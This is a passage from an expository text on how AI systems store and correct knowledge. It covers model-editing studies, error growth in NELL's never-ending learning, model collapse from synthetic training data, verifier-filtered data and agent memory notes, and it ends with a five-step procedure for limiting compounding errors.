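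Corrections in the weights have a similar problem. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion weights further training on changed facts, for example that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The models recalled the new facts 97 to 100 percent of the time, and the facts needed for the second step, such as who leads Japan, 86 to 91 percent of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30 percent of questions that combined the two, such as who leads the country of which she is a citizen. They had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Writing it out would probably have helped, since they could do each step separately.

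To find the cause, Shi examined the models' internal activity at the words "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. The middle layers use this activity to work out the second step. After normal training, it still mostly resembled the activity for the old country, because the training had changed the model's output in its last layers. Shi's method also trains this activity to match the activity when the model reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. The following results are for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

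| Training | Two-step questions right | Same kind of fact about others, still right | Unrelated facts, still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model, using its old facts | 54% | – | – |
| Normal further training | 30% | 42% | 83% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 66% | 92% |

The third column shows that normal training on one person's new citizenship had a large side effect. The model got more than half of the same kind of questions about other people wrong, though it had answered them correctly before. Shi's method reduced this damage, but about a third of those answers still became wrong. Practice questions that another model had written about the consequences did not help, and the model got 27 percent of the two-step questions right. Each correction used only a few sentences, whereas Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 varied documents to get a false fact to spread widely and found that direct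 editing did poorly.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found a related fault in a direct editing method. When the edit is made in a late layer, the new fact becomes available too late for the second step of a two-step question. Making the edit redundantly nearly doubled accuracy on these questions, raising it by at least 15.5 percentage points to roughly 32 percent, but the model's other answers became somewhat less accurate and its language less natural.

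### What a corrected model should believe

A better method also needs a clear goal. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) raises twelve objections, in three groups, to the usual idea of editing.

The first group of problems concerns what should follow from a correction. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to choose. Corrections also usually arrive without a source, which leaves the model no basis for deciding how far to trust them. Keeping all the model's knowledge consistent would also take computation needed for other tasks.

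The second group concerns tests. If we learn that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It reports a gap of up to 24 percent between edited facts and their consequences in small GPT-2 models. But one of its rules is that spouses typically share citizenship, so if an edit makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, her husband is supposed to become Australian too, although a model that leaves him British may well be right. Hase and colleagues add that most tests replace true facts with false ones, although earlier work found this easier than correcting errors.

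The third group concerns whether models have beliefs that we can edit. A model learns to imitate many authors who disagree, so it may not have a single opinion on a subject. Nothing in its training teaches it to revise an opinion, which is a different task from making one sentence more probable. A model can express 80 percent confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80 percent or by writing "I am 80 percent sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

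The first group also applies to explicit stores and to people. A truth maintenance system couldn't determine which country Obama and Trudeau share either. The third group is specific to trained models, and an experiment by Hase and colleagues supports part of it. They trained a model with 83 million weights on simple sentences about an invented world in which some facts make others likely. For example, where people studied affects their probable occupation. Because they had designed this world, they could calculate what a rational reader should conclude from each correction. The edited model always gave the corrected fact, but when the correction should also have changed another fact about the same person or thing, it gave the new answer only 1 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues point out that larger models might do better.

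### Errors that nobody notices

A lock that doesn't open reveals an error immediately, but other errors change results without any sign. If the assistant has stored a price for flour that is 10 percent too low, every household budget that includes flour will look normal but be slightly wrong.

A builder can make such errors noticeable by storing figures that have to agree. Bookkeepers enter every payment in two accounts so that a slip in one makes the totals differ.

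To estimate how many errors go unnoticed, the builder can plant 100 known errors in a copy of the store and use the copy normally for a month. If people and automatic checks notice 20 of them, about four in five errors go unnoticed. If they also notice 30 real errors in that month, there are probably about 150 real errors in the store. As with any test on invented errors, the real number may be higher.

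When someone corrects a premise, the system can recalculate the conclusions that depend on it and compare them with the old ones, as researchers did when they removed retracted trials from medical meta-analyses. The comparison can reveal wrong conclusions that nobody had questioned.

Corrections can also cause damage that is hard to notice. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (Anand, 2026) reports a test in which a model received 1,000 corrections one after another and was then tested on 174 other facts it had known well. The test measured how strongly the model favored its own answer over a different one in a document. Before the corrections, this preference varied a lot from fact to fact. After a cautious form of further training, the variation was 36 percent smaller, and the model's confidence was a worse guide to whether it had chosen correctly. Random changes of the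 same size to the weights had almost no effect.

In a second test, the model received one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document with each question.

| Corrections to Qwen2.5-7B | Exam score (MMLU) | Right answers with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| 1,000, by cautious further training | 62.75% | 47.1% |
| 1,000, by MEMIT (direct editing) | 60.5% | 45.4% |
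| 1,000, by AlphaEdit (direct editing) | 27.5% | 2.9% |

A builder who looked only at the exam score would think the cautious training had done no harm, but the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. AlphaEdit reduced the exam score almost to the level of guessing, yet the usual tests of the edits still looked good. The study is a preprint by a single author, and in a second model the size of the effect varied threefold when only the order of the corrections changed.

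A builder should therefore run the same tests before and after each batch of corrections. The tests should cover the consequences of each correction, negated questions, similar facts about other things, and questions with conflicting documents. If a batch damages 1 percent of the answers to one kind of question, a random sample of 300 questions of that kind will usually include at least one damaged answer.

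### Can error correction replace good initial knowledge?

If a system could correct its own errors well enough, it might not matter much what knowledge it started with. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes error correction central to intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge. Such knowledge explains observations by underlying mechanisms, and it comes from proposing ideas, criticizing them and correcting their errors. In his account, an AGI is a system that can create explanatory knowledge without limit. A pocket calculator contains knowledge about arithmetic but has no intelligence by this definition, because it can't learn.

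Thomas presents these definitions as conventions, so they can't settle how much initial knowledge a system needs. But he argues that any two AGIs could in principle work out each other's explanatory knowledge, which suggests that a bad start wouldn't matter in the long run. He also says AGIs may differ greatly in how efficiently they learn particular subjects.

Thomas's argument about observation shows why an early error can last. Suppose a system believes that a falling barometer causes storms. As long as it only watches, its predictions will be good, because the same drop in air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm. To discover the error, the system has to move the needle itself and see that no storm follows. It also has to be able to represent a common cause. Thomas calls an error unreachable when correcting it requires ideas that the system cannot represent. He argues that training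 a language model never extends the range of ideas it can represent, because the model's design stays fixed.

That doesn't show important errors lie outside the range, which is enormous for a large model. Models also read about people's experiments and can write programs to test their own ideas. But the barometer example holds for any system that only observes.

Errors also become harder to correct when there are more of them. Suppose each prediction relies on ten premises whose errors are independent, and the prediction fails whenever at least one premise is wrong.

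| Premises that are wrong | Predictions that fail | Failures caused by a single wrong premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 96% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% |
| 30% | 97% | 12% |

If 1 percent of the premises are wrong, a failed prediction is informative, and replacing one premise usually fixes it. If 30 percent are wrong, nearly every prediction fails, and even the right replacement usually leaves the prediction wrong, so the system can't easily tell that it has made progress. Coherent errors can be even worse, because they may not cause any predictions to fail.

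Good error correction therefore lowers the standard a foundation has to meet, but the system still needs enough correct knowledge to recognize a failure and trace its cause. For the household assistant, this includes knowing how to read a date, a sign and a receipt. The builder should check this knowledge first, along with any other knowledge where a single mistake does lasting harm. If the assistant wrongly tells a guest with a nut allergy that a cake contains no nuts, correcting the record afterwards won't help that guest.

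## Learning from the system's own conclusions without piling up errors

Correcting errors one at a time can't keep up if each error leads to several new ones before anyone notices it. This can happen in any system that keeps learning by itself, because it bases new conclusions on ones it has already accepted. It reads some text, accepts part of what it extracts, and relies on that when it reads more.

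### How errors grow from round to round

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when errors stay under control:

```
error rate of this round = b + g × error rate of the last round
```

Here b is the base rate, the share of new statements that would be wrong even if every earlier statement were right. The factor g measures how strongly earlier errors cause new ones. If every round adds the same number of statements, g is the average number of new errors that each error from the last round causes. The table assumes that b is 2 percent and that there are no errors at the start.

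| g | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 8.2% | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% | never |
| 1.1 | 2% | 12% | 32% | over 100% | never |

If g is below 1, the error rate settles at b / (1 − g). At g = 0.9, for example, a builder can halve that rate either by halving b or by reducing g to 0.8. If g is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until the formula no longer applies, since no more than 100 percent of statements can be wrong. Lowering b then only delays the rise.

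Suppose each new statement relies on three earlier ones and is wrong if any of them is. As long as errors are rare, g is about 3. A check that catches 80 percent of the resulting errors reduces g to about 0.6, while one that catches 60 percent reduces it only to about 1.2. But a check that relies on the accepted statements may catch new mistakes and still miss most inherited errors, which lowers b but hardly changes g.

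### NELL's first 67 days

In January 2010, a team at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program meant to read the web around the clock and get better at reading every day. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

The team gave NELL a list of 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each came with 10 to 15 examples. NELL also had two billion English sentences from 500 million web pages, and it could search the web for more. Four extractors proposed new statements:

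- One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of" before the name of a city.
- One searched the web for known members and looked for others in the same lists and tables.
- One learned what names look like. For example, a name that ends in "peak" is probably a mountain.
- One looked for rules among the stored statements, such as that athletes in the NBA play basketball.

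NELL accepted a proposed statement if one extractor was more than 90 percent confident in it, or if at least two extractors supported it with less confidence. It rejected contradictions, such as the same name being both an athlete and a sport. After each round, the extractors retrained on the enlarged store. NELL never withdrew a statement it had accepted.

The first two extractors calculated their confidence in a statement as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of learned patterns that had found it. They therefore needed only four patterns to pass 90 percent and reach 94 percent, even if an extractor had learned all four from the same mistaken example. About 43 percent of the accepted statements came from a single extractor.

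By the end, NELL had accepted 242,453 statements. Human judges examined 100 from each third of the run.

| Rounds | Statements accepted | Right in the sample | Estimated number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |
| All | 242,453 | 74% | 64,000 |

The judges counted outdated facts as right because NELL didn't record dates. With samples of 100, each percentage could easily be off by several points, but a fall from 90% to 57% is too large to be due to chance.

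Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. NELL found the easiest facts first, so later ones were harder to extract correctly, and some of its mistakes led it to make more. In the simple model, the first reason means that b rose, and the second means that g was well above zero. The three percentages don't show how much each contributed.

### How categories drifted

Researchers call this process *semantic drift*. In *Never Ending Language Learning*, Mitchell shows how it can start. A program that knows a few cities, such as Paris and Seattle, learns that the words "live in" often come before a city. It then reads that somebody lives in denial and stores "denial" as a city. From "denial" it learns that "traits such as" also comes before cities, so it stores "anxiety" and "selfishness" as cities too.

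Something similar happened to NELL's category of emotions. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) lists the category's first members, including shame, guilt and regret, which NELL had found with phrases like "tears of". By round 100, NELL had 2,636 emotions and 490 phrases for finding them. One of the later phrases was "other countries have expressed", which can come before "concern" but also before "full support". The newest emotions included "full support" and "policy relevance".

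The drift varied widely between categories. In every period, between 80 and 96 percent of the cities NELL added were correct. For card games, accuracy fell from 40 to 20 percent and then to zero in a sample of 25, because the extractors wrongly extracted phrases from casino advertisements. In that last period NELL added 2,472 entries to the card game category, more than four times as many as in either earlier period. A category can grow faster after it goes wrong, because there are far more advertising phrases to extract than real card games.

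Combining extractors improved accuracy. In a test over ten rounds, 41 percent of the category members that the phrase extractor found alone were correct, as were 59 percent of those that the extractor for lists and tables found alone. When NELL trained the two together and required their results to be consistent with the relations between categories, 90 percent were correct.

But the extractors all trained on the same store, so they could make the same mistakes. NELL had correctly stored cookies as a baked good. The phrase extractor then learned from web pages about browsers that baked goods come before the words "are enabled in", and it proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The name-based extractor gave the same result because the phrase ends in "cookies". Both methods had derived the error from the same correct statement.

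Mitchell concludes that a program can measure whether its statements are consistent but not whether they are correct. His team therefore studied when agreement among extractors shows how accurate they are, using the kind of calculation that works for three independent checkers. The cookie example shows why independence is hard to achieve in a program whose parts learn from one another.

### What brief human correction achieved

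People already reviewed the rules that NELL learned. One rule they rejected was that every team that plays basketball plays in the NBA. NELL rated it 94 percent reliable because the store contained 35 teams that fit it and none that contradicted it. For another 35 basketball teams, NELL had no information about the league. Reviewing a batch of rules took only a few minutes and was worthwhile, because an approved rule that added anything new implied about 70 new statements on average.

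After round 100, the team also began to correct the statements, spending five minutes on each category or relation every ten rounds. According to Mitchell and colleagues, about three quarters of the 182 categories and relations needed little or no correction, but 45 needed major repairs. The quickest repair was to delete everything NELL had added to a category after a certain round and label some of the wrong members as errors. Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*, an article on the university's website, mentions a few minutes of correction every two weeks, but at five minutes each, a full pass through all 182 would take about 15 hours.

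By October 2010, NELL had about 440,000 statements, and an estimated 87 percent of them were right, up from a low of 71 percent. Part of this gain came from deleting wrong statements, so it doesn't by itself show that NELL had become better at reading.

To measure that, Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *Never-Ending Learning*, had versions of NELL from ten different rounds read the same web text. The version from round 166 did better than those from rounds 261 to 731, which the researchers attribute to human corrections. NELL had received 31 percent of all its human feedback between rounds 100 and 166, and its accuracy fell again when people corrected it less.

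NELL's accuracy later recovered. In November 2014, after 886 rounds, 85 percent of the ten new statements with the highest confidence in each of 31 categories and relations were correct. The earlier figure of 57 percent isn't comparable because it covered everything NELL accepted. By then NELL held 89 million statements, only 2 million of them with high confidence, and it could also delete old ones.

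Some coherent errors remained. For example, NELL concluded that phrases ending in "layer" are positions on sports teams, perhaps because "player" ends in the same letters, so it listed "cloud layer" as one. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of knowledge bases, notes that people still stepped in occasionally to prevent drift. NELL seems to have stopped adding facts around 2018.

### Models trained on model output

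The same kind of loop can form when developers train new language models on text that older models wrote. The web also contains more and more of this text, which enters pre-training data along with everything else.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. They called this degradation *model collapse*.

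Rare material disappears first when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose each model writes 1,000 documents for the next one and, on average, mentions every fact as often as its own training text did. A fact that appears in one document out of 1,000 will be missing from the next set about 37 percent of the time, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it.

| Documents that mention the fact at first | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 5 | Lost after 10 |
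|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | almost never | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | almost never | almost never | almost never |

The later models contain less knowledge, even though none of these models has produced a false statement. Real models also make mistakes, and the next generation learns those too. Losing rare material particularly hinders error correction, because a new discovery may be as rare as the oddest mistake. In 1982, the claim that bacteria cause stomach ulcers would have been among the first to disappear.

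Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on discarding the earlier data in each generation. If developers keep the real data and add the synthetic data to it, the errors stay limited.

Suppose a model has to learn the average height of a group of people from 100 real measurements. Heights typically differ from the average by 7 cm, so the estimate is typically off by 0.7 cm. The model generates 100 new heights around its estimate for the next model, and so on for 100 generations. If each model learns only from the newest heights, every generation adds another independent error of 0.7 cm. If each model learns from all the heights so far, the newest ones are half of the data for the second model, a third for the next, and so on, so their errors count less and less:

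```
newest data only   0.7 × √100                       = 7 cm
all data so far    0.7 × √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)     < 0.9 cm
```

Keeping the old data prevents the collapse, but the synthetic heights still make the estimate's error slightly larger than the 0.7 cm from the real measurements alone.

This works less well for coherent errors. Suppose every model makes the people it generates 0.1 cm too tall. After 100 generations, the average is 9.9 cm too high if each model learns from only the newest data, and 0.4 cm too high if each learns from all the data. Even with all the data, the error keeps growing, though very slowly, because the real measurements become an ever smaller share of the data.

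A builder can stop the error from growing by making real data a fixed share of each training run. In the simple model, with g equal to the share of synthetic data, the error settles at 0.9 cm when 10 percent of the data is real and at 0.1 cm when 50 percent is real.

### Synthetic data that has passed a check

Developers often check synthetic data before they train on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression, a method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. Without a verifier, repeated training on synthetic data made the results worse and worse. With a suitable verifier, the results moved towards what the paper calls the verifier's knowledge center, roughly the answer that best fits the verifier's existing knowledge. This happened with both regularly arranged and random inputs.

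Training with a verifier prevents collapse, but the model picks up the verifier's errors. If the true value is 10, the verifier's knowledge points to 11, and each round of training halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model converges to 11.

| Round | Model's value | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10.81 | 0.81 |
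| Many | 11 | 1 |

The model is more accurate than the verifier after two rounds, but after many rounds it has the same error as the verifier. A builder should therefore decide when to stop by testing the model on facts that the verifier didn't supply.

The verifier's acceptance rate can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The verifier rejects 270 of the wrong answers but accepts the other 30 because they match an error in its own knowledge. The next model trains on the 730 accepted answers, of which 4 percent are wrong. If it reproduces them perfectly, the acceptance rate rises from 73 to 100 percent, but the verifier can no longer improve the model because it accepts all the remaining errors.

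This kind of training is therefore more useful in some subjects than in others. Software can verify arithmetic answers almost perfectly, but a model that itself checks the new scientific claims it reads may hardly be able to tell discoveries from falsehoods, as the test of Autolearn showed.

Learning from earlier learners doesn't have to end in collapse. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study of a simple type of network, predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable and orderly set of data, but notes that the theory must be extended to cover more realistic networks. Even if it is extended, the data that learners settle on may still be false.

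### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, sometimes over weeks or months. Many agents store notes about what they have done and reread them before similar tasks. An early mistake recorded in these notes can then affect later work, even if the model is never trained on it.

Suppose the household assistant finds the bakery closed on Easter Sunday and writes, "The bakery closes on Sundays." From then on it sends someone for bread on Saturdays, so it never checks whether the bakery is open on other Sundays. A few weeks later it summarizes its notes and writes that the household has always bought its bread on Saturdays because of the bakery's hours. The second note seems to be based on months of experience, but it adds no evidence that the bakery closes on Sundays.

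Zidi Xiong and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a new task closely resembled one in memory, agents usually produced a similar solution, so mistakes in old records led to mistakes in new ones. Adding records more selectively and deleting unhelpful ones improved the agents' performance over time.

Having the agent review its own notes is a less dependable remedy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* summarizes research on models that revise their own work. Revision usually stops helping after a few rounds, and models often fail to correct a mistake even when they have its location. Faulty reflection can also strengthen a false belief. If an agent stores such reflections, they can affect later tasks too.

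Notes also lose details when an agent rewrites them. If each rewrite has a 95 percent chance of preserving the date, the date has only a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rewrites. The assistant should therefore keep the original record, "closed on 5 April 2026", and write each new summary from the original records instead of the previous summary.

The assistant should also test some of its notes by acting against them. Suppose it has noted that a bakery is closed on Sundays. If it sends someone there on one in ten Sundays, chosen at random, it will discover a mistake after ten Sundays on average. If the note is right and a wasted trip costs $5, the test costs an average of 50 cents per Sunday. The assistant shouldn't test a note this way if acting against it could hurt someone, as with a note about a nut allergy.

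### A procedure for learning in rounds

Five precautions address the different ways in which these loops go wrong.

1. Admit a new conclusion only if at least two pieces of evidence support it and their provenance leads back to different outside sources. This addresses false agreement. NELL would have kept "persistent cookies" as a candidate, because both extractors relied on the stored statement about cookies. The rule also keeps out true discoveries that have only one source so far, so the system should store these separately until it can test them.

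2. Keep a trusted core of statements that people have checked and that the system can't change. Use part of it in every round of training, with a fixed share of the influence, and hide the rest from the system for tests. This addresses drift. NELL started with 10 to 15 examples of emotions, but by round 100 they were only about half a percent of the category. People still need a way to correct the core from outside, because it will contain mistakes too.

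3. Audit a random sample of the newest statements in each category. This addresses errors that an overall average hides, such as those among the card games. If 10 percent of a category's new statements are wrong, a sample of 25 will include at least one of them 93 percent of the time. The auditors can also estimate g by following the records from some wrong statements to their dependents. If 100 wrong statements from one round have led to 60 new ones in the next, g is about 0.6.

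4. Limit how much the system can build on its own conclusions. This addresses runaway growth. If b is 2 percent and g is 1.2, the error rate keeps rising. If at most half of the premises may come from the system itself, g falls to about 0.6 and the rate settles at 5 percent. Another way is to limit the number of rounds between a conclusion and outside evidence. Even with g at 1.1, three rounds produce an error rate of only 6.6 percent. These limits have to be strict enough to matter. NELL could accept at most 250 new statements per category in each round, but it rarely reached that number.

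5. Save a copy of the whole system after every round, so that people can return to an earlier one. This addresses errors that get past the other four precautions. Undoing the last third of NELL's first 67 days would have removed about 33,000 wrong statements but also 43,000 right ones, so it is better to roll back only the categories that have drifted. The builder also has to restore the learned phrases, rules or weights from the same time. If the phrase "are enabled in" stays in the system, the cookies will come back in the next round.
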